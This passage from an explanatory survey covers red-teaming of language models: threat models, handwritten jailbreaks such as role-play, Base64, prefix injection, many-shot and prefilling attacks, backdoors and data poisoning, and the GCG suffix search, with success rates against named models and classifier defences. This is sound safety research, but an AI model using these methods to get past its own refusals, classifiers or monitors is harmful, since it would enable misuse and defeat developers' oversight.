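# Technical red-teaming methods for language models: prompt attacks, training-data extraction, backdoors and data poisoning

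## Red teaming a language model: attackers, access and stages of training

Red teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails, for the benefit of its owner or the public. An attack on a large language model may be a prompt that draws out help the developer meant to withhold, a series of queries that recovers private text from the training data, or a set of planted documents that changes what the model learns. Developers red-team their own models before release, and outside researchers attack models already in use. How much a successful attack matters depends largely on what the attacker needed. A prompt that any customer can type poses a different danger from an attack that requires a copy of the model and a week of computing.

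### Where the practice comes from

The term "red teaming" comes from the Cold War. In simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes this history and traces the colours further back, to a Prussian tabletop war game of 1812 in which the enemy had the red pieces.

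The term later widened. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, the Defense Science Board (2003), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted devil's advocates and independent advisers as red teams, alongside people who play the enemy. All of these groups deliberately challenged the plans and assumptions of the organisation that set them up. One success the Board cited was a US Navy programme from the early 1970s that looked for ways the Soviet Union could threaten American missile submarines. Its staff saw the details of the submarine programme and answered to a senior official outside it. The Board noted that a sponsor can vary how much access a red team gets, and the same choice shapes nearly every experiment on language models.

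In computing, the practice grew out of time-sharing, which from the 1960s let several people use one machine at once, so one user's programs could potentially reach another's data. RAND tried to bypass the security controls of some early time-sharing systems for the government, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*. In 1972 an Air Force panel under the consultant James Anderson reported that "tiger teams" had succeeded whenever they attacked an existing system. The panel thought patching the holes was probably futile and proposed moving the security functions into a small core of the operating system. Methods were still crude. *Security Test and Evaluation Tools* (Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood, 1974) described "penetration testing" as searching a system's source materials by hand.

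Language-model red teaming also draws on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how a system learns statistically from data. In 2004 researchers noted that spammers could defeat a spam filter by adding innocent words to their messages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the earliest attacks on training data to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Wide interest in red teaming AI came only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

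AI systems present the Anderson panel's difficulty in a new form. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out that programmers can often close a hole in ordinary software with a small code change, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. They advise designers to put layers of security around the model and not to rely on the model being secure.

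Practitioners still disagree about what red teaming covers. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outside contractors described simulated attacks that look for technical faults, while a risk manager described advance testing to keep harmful content out of a product. Sinha and colleagues hold that emulating a real adversary is the defining feature, and that testing the model alone is not enough because attackers target the weakest part of the whole system. In a review they cite, none of the 69 papers on cybersecurity red teams described an attack on an AI component, and none of the 99 papers on AI red teams reported exploiting the ordinary software around the model. Majumdar and colleagues go further and want red teams to question a project from its conception, including whether it needs AI at all. Much of the technical literature covers attacks on a model alone. A successful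 attack of this kind shows a weakness in the model, but whether harm follows depends on the filters, permissions and people around it.

A red team looks for the worst case and changes its approach as it learns, whereas a benchmark tests every model on the same fixed questions and usually reports an average. An audit checks a system or a company against a stated standard, and an auditor may do that from documents and logs without attacking anything. These categories overlap. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) points to scholarship that treats red teaming as one method of auditing, and a collection of old attacks becomes a benchmark once researchers stop changing it. One successful attack proves that a failure exists, but a run of failed attempts proves much less because, as Vassilev and colleagues warn, an attacker with more time, money or luck may find what the testers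 missed.

### The parts of a language model that attackers use

An online shop that sells kitchen appliances might use an assistant built on a language model to answer its customers. The shop pays a developer for the use of the model and adapts it.

The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "Your refund will arrive within five", the shop's model might give "working" a probability of 0.6 and "days" 0.3, and spread the remaining 0.1 over everything else. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

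P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens, and the bar means "given". Many attacks search for an input that makes a particular output probable. Others use the probabilities as evidence of what was in the training data.

Pretraining gives the model its general abilities. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, to raise the probability it gives to the actual next token. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need 11 trillion tokens of text. Developers gather that much text by copying much of the public web, which is more than any staff could read. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given and may well follow a customer's question with more questions like those on a help forum.

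Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and it turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI set a pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company first trained the model on good answers written by people, then trained a second model to predict which of several answers people would prefer, and used those predictions as a reward to adjust the first. Refusal training uses the same methods to teach a model to decline harmful requests. It makes a refusal the likely response but may leave the underlying knowledge in place, so an attacker can try to extract it. Refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Against the Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 120 papers, covers this as a separate problem. The shop's assistant would have this problem if it declined to explain how to sharpen a knife.

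The shop then adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that its software places before each customer's message. These might tell the model to be polite, discuss only the shop's products and never reveal another customer's details. The shop also connects the model to tools. When the model writes a command in the right format, the software runs it, for example to look up an order or issue a refund, and returns the result to the model as text. A model that works through a task in repeated steps of this kind is called an agent.

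The model receives the system prompt, the customer's question and a product review fetched from the website as one sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. They compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

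Customers use a production model, which is the model together with its filters and other safeguards. Some developers instead publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Such an open-weight model has no safeguards outside the weights unless whoever runs it adds them.

### What the attacker wants, has and can wait for

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, nobody can tell whether an attack could harm the appliance shop or would work only on a laboratory copy of its model.

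Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' aims into four categories. In what they call misuse, the attacker wants harmful help that the developer trained the model to refuse. Other attackers want private data, such as a customer's address, the shop's system prompt or text from the training set. A third aim is to violate the model's integrity by altering its behaviour, so that a shopping assistant steers buyers towards a faulty kettle, for example. The fourth is to break the service, for instance by getting the model to perform a long and pointless task before each answer.

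An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, which on some services include token probabilities. Some services also let users adjust how randomly the software picks tokens. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can calculate how a change in the input would shift the probability of a chosen output. Vassilev and colleagues define "white-box" more strictly, to include knowledge of the training data, and use "gray-box" for anything in between. An attacker with no direct contact with the model may still control something it takes in, such as a web page the assistant will read or a document in its training data.

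Black-box attacks are the most practical. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system holds up in the worst case. These attacks assume access to the model's internals, which is a strong assumption for a closed commercial model. Everyone has that access to an open-weight model, and the developer cannot fix flaws in copies that people have already downloaded. An attacker with the weights may not need a clever prompt, because a little fine-tuning can remove the refusals. An attacker who knows the defences can also design or adjust an attack to defeat a particular one, which is called an adaptive attack. Older attacks alone are an easy test of a defence, because they were not designed to defeat it.

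An attacker's options also depend on the stage of training. Before training, an attacker can place text where a developer is likely to collect it. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy expired web domains that a published dataset still lists and replace their content. During training, an attacker might contribute fine-tuning examples or ratings of answers, or supply a model that already contains a hidden fault. After training, an attacker is mostly limited to sending queries and supplying documents, but can also change the weights if they are available.

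These stages overlap when a system keeps learning from its users. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations, and users corrupted it so quickly that the company withdrew it within a day. Tay used older technology, but the shop would run a similar risk if it fine-tuned its assistant every month on recent customer chats.

### The families of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. People can write jailbreaks by hand or use programs to search for them. In prompt injection, text from a less trusted source makes the model disobey instructions from a more trusted source. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document or a tool's output. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim of an indirect injection.

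Extraction gets a model to output memorised training text, word for word or nearly so. Membership inference only tests whether a given text was in the training data. Data poisoning changes a model's behaviour by planting examples in that data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering directly with the weights.

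| Attack family | When the attacker acts | Access needed | What fails | At the appliance shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreak | After training | Queries | Limits on misuse | A customer hides a request for dangerous instructions inside a role-play and gets an answer |
| Automatically found prompt | After training | Queries, or the weights of this or a similar model | Limits on misuse | A program tries thousands of wordings until one gets past the refusal |
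| Indirect prompt injection | After training | Control of a document or tool output | Integrity, privacy or availability | Text in a product review causes the assistant to send a customer's order history to a stranger |
| Training-data extraction | After training | Queries; token probabilities help | Privacy | The assistant outputs a home address from old support chats |
| Membership inference | After training | Queries, usually with token probabilities | Privacy | A rival firm works out that a certain complaint letter was in the fine-tuning data |
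| Data poisoning | Before or during training | Some of the training data | Integrity or availability | Fake forum posts teach the assistant to recommend a faulty kettle |
| Backdoor | Before or during training, and again when the trigger appears | Training data or weights, and a way to get the trigger into the input | Integrity or limits on misuse | The assistant behaves normally until a message contains a secret phrase, then approves any refund |

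*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by the direction of influence between data and model. It groups jailbreaks with poisoning because in both cases data acts on the model, and extraction with membership inference because both reveal information about the model's data. This classification obscures a difference that matters to defenders, who can block a jailbreak during use but may have to retrain the model to remove poison. It does help show how one attack can aid another. The paper cites work in which poisoning made a model more vulnerable to membership inference, and membership inference in turn helps an attacker identify which outputs are real training text.

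*Safety at Scale* (2025), a survey of 574 technical papers on language, image and agent systems, found that about 60% of the work was on attacks and 40% on defences. Jailbreaks and backdoors were among the most studied attacks.

Most of these papers report an attack success rate, which in its simplest form is the number of test cases in which the attack worked divided by the number tried. Suppose the shop's red team takes 200 harmful requests, puts each one into the same jailbreak and sends it once. A human judge decides that 30 of the replies give real help, so the attack success rate is 30/200, or 15%. The same model could have a quite different rate with ten attempts per request or a more lenient judge.

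## Jailbreak prompts written by people

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, users began posting prompts on social media that got past its refusals. These prompts became known as jailbreaks. Writing one takes no special software and often no technical knowledge.

### What counts as a jailbreak

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) formally defines a jailbreak attack. The attacker wants an answer to a prompt P that the model would refuse, so they submit a modified prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the model answers P′ with an on-topic response to P. In the paper's mildest example, P asks which tools would cut down a stop sign.

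Most hard cases can be settled by asking whether the model gave real help that its developer had trained it to refuse. Suppose a user pastes in an extremist pamphlet and asks for a translation. The user already has the text, and a historian or content moderator might need the translation. If the developer allows such translations, this is not a jailbreak. Translating a weapons manual that the user cannot read is different, because it supplies instructions the user lacked. Similarly, a story about a bomb-maker is an ordinary story unless its dialogue contains instructions that would work in real life.

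The answer to a dual-use question can be used to protect people or to harm them. A customer of the appliance shop might ask which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. A developer would probably want the assistant to answer, so getting an answer is not a jailbreak even if this customer means harm. An attacker also doesn't need a jailbreak where the developer has left a gap in the safeguards. NIST evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards allowed help with developing software exploits. An attacker who asks for that help directly misuses the model without jailbreaking it.

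Researchers treat a compliant but useless answer differently depending on what they are studying. Wei and colleagues studied how refusals fail, so they counted any on-topic reply as a success, whatever its quality. They labelled a reply "unclear" if it missed the topic, for example by explaining how to make a bath bomb. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), a study from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, used a stricter test. A reply counted as a success only if one grading model scored it at least 4 out of 5 for usefulness to someone planning harm and a second labelled it harmful. An answer with no usable content is strictly a failed jailbreak, even though the model did not refuse.

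Some surveys, including *Breaking to Build* (Hill, Parla and colleagues, 2025), list jailbreak techniques under "direct prompt injection". The two attacks can use identical wording, but a jailbreak overrides the model's refusal training, while a prompt injection overrides instructions from a more trusted source.

### Two explanations for why refusal training fails

Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. They called the first competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. In an attack called prefix injection, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer by agreeing enthusiastically and then to deal with the request. This instruction looks harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless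 instructions, so the model begins as told. Text that starts by agreeing rarely turns into a refusal in the pretraining data, so the harmful answer is then the likely continuation.

To test whether the wording mattered, the researchers put 32 harmful requests to GPT-4. Prefix injection worked on 22% of them, but only on 6% when a simple greeting replaced the agreeing prefix. A prompt that banned common refusal phrases worked on 25%, but on none when its rules were reversed to encourage apologies.

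They doubted that larger models would solve this problem, because InstructGPT's training method penalises the fine-tuned model for drifting too far from the base model. Even refusal training therefore balances safety against continuing text as the base model would.

The second weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model can learn to follow requests in forms it was never trained to refuse. One example is Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Requests written in Base64, with an instruction to answer in the same encoding, succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The older, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable because it mostly could not follow these requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear.

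Combining techniques worked best. A prompt that combined an agreeable opening, a ban on refusals, Base64, and constraints on style and format succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude v1.3. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded on each model. The researchers then tried the three strongest attacks on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude v1.3.

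These results are dated, but later work still relies on the explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies it to combined attacks, on the hypothesis that a model may withstand each technique alone but fail when an attacker combines them in a way its training did not cover. The evidence for the two causes remains indirect, because Wei and colleagues could not inspect the weights or training data of the commercial models they attacked. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the explanation as a prominent hypothesis and the specific reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

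### Role-play, disguise and persuasion

Role-play is a good example of competing objectives. DAN, a prompt that circulated widely in ChatGPT's first months, gave the model dense instructions for playing a character and told it to begin its answers with the character's name. Following the instructions and staying in character both discouraged a refusal. Developers can train models against familiar patterns. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless request inside the same role-play, and it remained vulnerable to other attacks. DAN prompts are still used as a standard test. In February 2026, AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, recorded a run of them against the model Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, in which an automatic detector passed only 100 of 256 replies.

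Encodings are the clearest case of mismatched generalisation. Attackers have used Morse code, Pig Latin and sensitive words split into pieces. Hill and colleagues attribute the success of translation attacks to inconsistencies in multilingual safety training. A language that is rare in the refusal data should be especially useful to an attacker. But the model has to understand the encoded or translated request. When Wei and colleagues used ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, 62% of GPT-4's replies were unclear.

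Neither explanation fully covers persuasion. A user may claim to need dangerous information for teaching or research, which sets helpfulness against safety. But sometimes the claim is true and the developer wants the model to help. A model that accepts a false claim has misjudged the user, and it might do so even if it balanced its goals perfectly.

Gradual steering spreads the attack over a conversation. The attacker starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps. Each answer becomes part of the text that the model continues, so the model has a growing pattern of cooperation to maintain. This suggests that the attack exploits competing objectives. If refusal training consisted mostly of single blunt requests, slow conversations would also be unfamiliar to the model. Wei and colleagues left multi-turn attacks an open question, and researchers now often use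 a second language model to conduct them.

### Many-shot prompts

A many-shot prompt contains a long invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, followed by the attacker's real question. Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested this on models from 2023 in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. The basic attack needs an API, the interface through which programs use a model, because ordinary chat windows do not let users insert invented replies from the assistant.

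The researchers think the attack uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They found that its strength follows a power law in the number of examples, n:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer, so a lower value means a more effective attack. C sets the starting difficulty, α sets how quickly extra examples help, and K is the floor that the value approaches. In an invented case where C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is zero, the probability of the harmful answer is e^(−8), or about 0.03%, with one example. It rises to e^(−2), about 14%, with 16 examples and e^(−0.5), about 61%, with 256.

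Refusal training raised C but did not reduce α. If training doubled C in the invented case, the attacker could cancel the effect with four times as many examples. Even training on many-shot prompts raised only the starting difficulty. That may be enough for a model that accepts only short inputs, but developers keep extending the limit, and Kimi advertises a limit of a million tokens for its K3.1 Pro model. Larger models also tended to learn faster from the examples. Placing a warning before and after the user's text worked much better than training, cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% on a set of requests involving deception. The researchers had not yet measured how much such warnings impair ordinary use.

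An attacker does not need examples of the specific harm they want. Varied examples from other topics got the model to comply with requests for deception about as well as examples of deception did, although examples about discrimination alone did not.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. But *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that prompt length mattered most. In its tests, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, even repeated examples or random filler text could get past a model's safeguards. In-context learning cannot easily explain why filler works, because filler contains no pattern of compliance to copy. Refusal training may not have covered such long inputs, as mismatched generalisation would predict. When the examples do show an assistant complying, in-context learning and mismatched generalisation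 probably both contribute.

### Writing the start of the model's answer

Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the software around it and can write the first words of its answer. Several companies offer the same feature, called prefilling, through their APIs. A model normally chooses its first token given only the request x. In a prefill attack, the attacker fixes the first k tokens, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and the model chooses the next one from the distribution

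P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

Prefix injection asks the model to open its answer agreeably, which it may refuse to do. Prefilling avoids this by writing the opening for the model. Refusal training often works by making refusal words very likely at the start of an answer, and prefilling starts the model after that point. Competing objectives explain why the model then continues. Mismatched generalisation may also contribute if training included few answers that begin to comply and then refuse. Wei and colleagues limited attackers to ordinary chat messages, which excluded prefilling, but it still counts as a jailbreak because the planted words are part of the model's input.

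Struppek and colleagues tested 23 kinds of opening, in five versions each, on 50 open-weight models. As a control, they sent each request 115 times with no opening. On five of six large recent models, the best single kind of opening produced harmful help for between 74% and more than 90% of requests. An attacker who tried all 115 openings succeeded on nearly every request. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the six, the success rate was 75%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family.

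The wording of the opening made a large difference. On average, a general agreement to help worked on 19.6% of requests, an agreement that named the request worked on 47.1%, and text that imitated an internal system message worked on 73.7%.

Reasoning models write out working before they answer. When the researchers planted the opening in the working, several models produced the harmful material there and then refused in the final answer. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave harmful help on only 25% of requests in this version, but on at least 99% when the researchers left the working blank and planted words in the answer itself. Skipping the working lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. An opening that imitated the model's own safety check avoided most of that loss and still worked on 92.2% of harmful requests.

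### Collections of requests and prompts

A red team needs harmful requests and jailbreaks to put them in, and researchers collect both. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic released transcripts of crowdworkers trying to get harmful replies from language models. These were conversations, so other researchers had to adapt them into standalone requests. Wei and colleagues adapted 16 requests that together covered all 17 kinds of harm labelled in the transcripts, and added the 16 examples that OpenAI had published in its GPT-4 report. Developers had used such examples to guide their safety training, so their models should have been well prepared for them.

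Some of the jailbreaks in the same study came from jailbreakchat.com, a website where people shared prompts and voted on them. The researchers took the two with the most votes and the two with the highest site score on 13 April 2023. The most successful of these popular prompts worked on 75% of the requests to GPT-4 but on none of those to Claude v1.3.

The requests in newer collections are more carefully chosen. ClearHarm contains 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and avoids dual-use questions by including only requests that are harmful on any reasonable reading. StrongREJECT has 313 requests on a wider range of subjects, including disinformation, hate and non-violent crime. A fixed collection lets researchers compare models and repeat a test later. But once it is public, developers can train on it, and a model may then do well on those requests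 without being much harder to attack.

### FAR.AI's tests of two open-weight models

Two of FAR.AI's tests in 2026 show how differently a model can respond to direct requests and to attacks. In May, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *Security Stress Test*. The model refused all of the researchers' direct requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three attacks that they considered within reach of someone with little skill.

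| Attack | Method | What the attacker must control | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | A prompt from social media that simulates an unrestricted test mode | User's message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False authority | An invented user with special permission | User's message and system prompt | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilled answer | A fake safety check that rates the request as safe | User's message, system prompt and start of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

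The success rate was between 98% and 100% in every subject area. The public jailbreak dated from the time of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and worked unchanged on the new one. The researchers sent everything through DeepSeek's official API, so any checks the company ran there did not stop the attacks either. They do not state how many requests they used or how they judged the replies, which makes small differences between the three rates hard to interpret, but the difference from the direct requests is too large for these gaps in the reporting to explain.

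In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported a similar contrast in Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when the researchers wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time. The requests covered chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The February study of prefilling had counted an attack as successful if any of 115 openings worked, many of them written for the specific request. The attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro needed only one opening, which anyone who has it can reuse without understanding why it works.

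Both models would have scored as very safe on a test that used only direct requests. Their refusal training changed their ordinary behaviour, but it offered little protection against someone willing to spend an afternoon trying to bypass it.

### Classifiers and other defences of closed models

A company that keeps its weights private can add defences that users cannot remove. Besides refusal training, it can run a separate model, called an input classifier, that checks each prompt for signs of dangerous use, and an output classifier that checks the answer and can block it. Some companies also monitor a model's reasoning before it answers. An attacker then has to find wording that gets past these defences and still produces something useful.

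Wei and colleagues warned that a filter less capable than the model it guards may miss an attack. For instance, a filter that cannot decode Base64 will not detect a harmful request written in it. They argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model.

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparison of four closed models, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and used software to recombine them, sending several hundred thousand prompts in all. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. They then estimated what it would cost an attacker with the same tools to find one.

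An attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every area tested cost $58 to develop, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000. All four companies keep their models' weights private, so private weights alone do not explain the difference. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. The researchers attacked each system as a whole, so their results cannot separate the effect of the classifiers from that of refusal training.

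The prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who could learn from each result found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks, which might work against a model that passed this test.

Closed models also have the advantage that their developers can fix them after release. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI reports that its findings led OpenAI and Google to make fixes to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek cannot fix downloaded copies of V4-Pro.

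### How much danger a jailbreak reveals

A working jailbreak shows that an attacker can write at least one prompt that gets past a model's refusals. If the answer is accurate and detailed, it also shows that refusal training left the dangerous ability in place. Most tests do not establish whether the answers are accurate. Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers in their prefilling study were correct, which would have required experts in sensitive fields. They expected most to be right because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. They also asked mainly for general information and did not test the specialised technical problems that someone building a weapon would have to solve.

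Some attacks damage the model's abilities, as seen in GPT-OSS's mathematics scores, which may make the model less useful to a criminal. Others do not; DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken.

The danger also depends on the model's capabilities, because a jailbreak can give an attacker only the abilities that the model already has. In NIST's published evaluation, Kimi K3 got an average of 17 steps into a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. The same jailbreak success rate is therefore more worrying in a stronger model, and an old jailbreak that still works becomes more dangerous with each more capable release.

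## Adversarial prompts found by automated search

A person writing a jailbreak has to guess what might get past a refusal, but a program can search for one automatically if it can score each attempt. It changes the prompt, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats, often hundreds of thousands of times. The resulting prompts may contain strings of unrelated word fragments that nobody would think of writing.

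### Scoring a prompt

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) established the standard approach in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They left the harmful request unchanged and added a suffix, a short run of extra tokens. Their program searched for the suffix that made the model most likely to begin its answer with a chosen phrase agreeing to help and restating the request. Like prefix injection and prefilling, this attack exploits a model's tendency to comply once its answer has begun with agreement.

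The program minimises a quantity called the loss:

L(s) = −log P(y₁, …, y_H | r, s) = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | r, s, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here r is the request, s is the suffix, and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the target opening. The loss falls as the opening becomes more probable. With natural logarithms, the loss is 4.6 when the opening has a probability of 1% and 0.7 when it has a probability of 50%.

A complete harmful answer would be a hard target to use because a request has many possible answers, and the one the researchers chose might be unlikely for that model. It would also fit only one request, and they wanted suffixes that worked on many. Targeting only the first word, "Sure", could produce suffixes that don't get the model to answer the harmful request, since a suffix that changed the subject and asked for a joke would also make "Sure" a likely reply.

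The search is hard because tokens are discrete. Someone attacking an image classifier can darken a pixel very slightly and see whether the score improves, but a token can only be replaced with a different one. A program also can't try every combination, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues called their method greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It needs white-box access, because it uses the model's weights to estimate which token swaps are worth testing. Starting from a placeholder suffix of 20 tokens, the program repeats four steps:

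1. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the token at each position. To do this, it treats the choice of token as if it could vary continuously. One calculation then gives an estimate of how every possible swap would change the loss.
2. For each position, it shortlists the 256 tokens with the best estimates.
3. It picks 512 swaps at random from the shortlists and runs the model on each resulting suffix to measure the true loss.
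4. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss.

The researchers usually ran 500 rounds, which means 256,000 measurements of the true loss.

Suppose the vocabulary has only five tokens, A to E, and the suffix is currently A C. The target opening has a probability of 1%, so the loss is 4.61. Each of the two positions has four possible replacements. The program shortlists the best two for each position, then picks three of those four swaps to test.

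| New suffix | Change in loss estimated from the gradient | True probability of the opening | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| D C | −1.4 | 0.8% | 4.83 |
| A B | −1.1 | 5% | 3.00 |
| B C | −0.9 | 2% | 3.91 |
| A E | −0.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

The program keeps A B and starts the next round from there. D C had the best estimate but made the opening less likely. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but replacing a token is a large one, so the program needs the third step to check the estimates.

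An older method, AutoPrompt, chose one position in advance and tested swaps only there. GCG considers every position at once, which made it much more successful. When the goal was to make a model output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and on 57% with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% and 3%, respectively.

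The researchers also looked for universal suffixes, which work on many requests. They summed the losses for 25 requests, adding each request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. On 100 requests not used in the search, the resulting suffix worked 98% of the time for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2. Suffixes aimed at a single request can also work on others. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), researchers made 1,200 such suffixes for Google's small Gemma 2 model, and most worked on at least 2% of a much larger set of requests.

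### Transfer between models

An attack transfers if it was developed on one model and also works on another. Transfer matters because an attacker could run GCG on an open-weight model and use the suffix against a closed one.

Zou and colleagues developed suffixes on versions of Vicuna and a similar model, Guanaco, then tested them on commercial models by adding them to 388 new requests. They counted a request as a success if at least one of their suffixes worked.

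| Target model in 2023 | Request alone | At least one suffix worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 66.0% |

The researchers suggested that the suffixes might transfer well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT. In one of their runs, transfer improved for roughly the first half of the 500 rounds and then declined, although the loss on the source models was still falling slowly. The suffix had probably begun to exploit quirks of those models.

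Transfer to current closed models looks much weaker than in these earlier results. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, to find prompt injections that would make an agent take an action its user had not asked for. They then tested the same text on other models, using only cases where the attack had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. It succeeded between 22% and 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for the universal version of the attack.

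Transfer can fail between small open-weight models too. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), jailbreak suffixes made on Mistral-7B had no success on Gemma models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes transferred more readily from a better-aligned Llama model to a less aligned Qwen model than in the other direction.

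An attacker may be able to improve these odds by searching on several different models at once. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, did this with models that divide text into tokens differently, which is awkward for GCG because its gradients apply to one vocabulary. Adding Llama 3 to their group of source models raised success on GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0%. Longer suffixes worked best on the source model, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better. The closed models tested were old, so it is unclear whether the approach would work on GPT-5 or its successors.

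### Search without gradients

A program can also make random changes to the prompt and keep those that help. This method needs only the probabilities of the output tokens, which some APIs provide.

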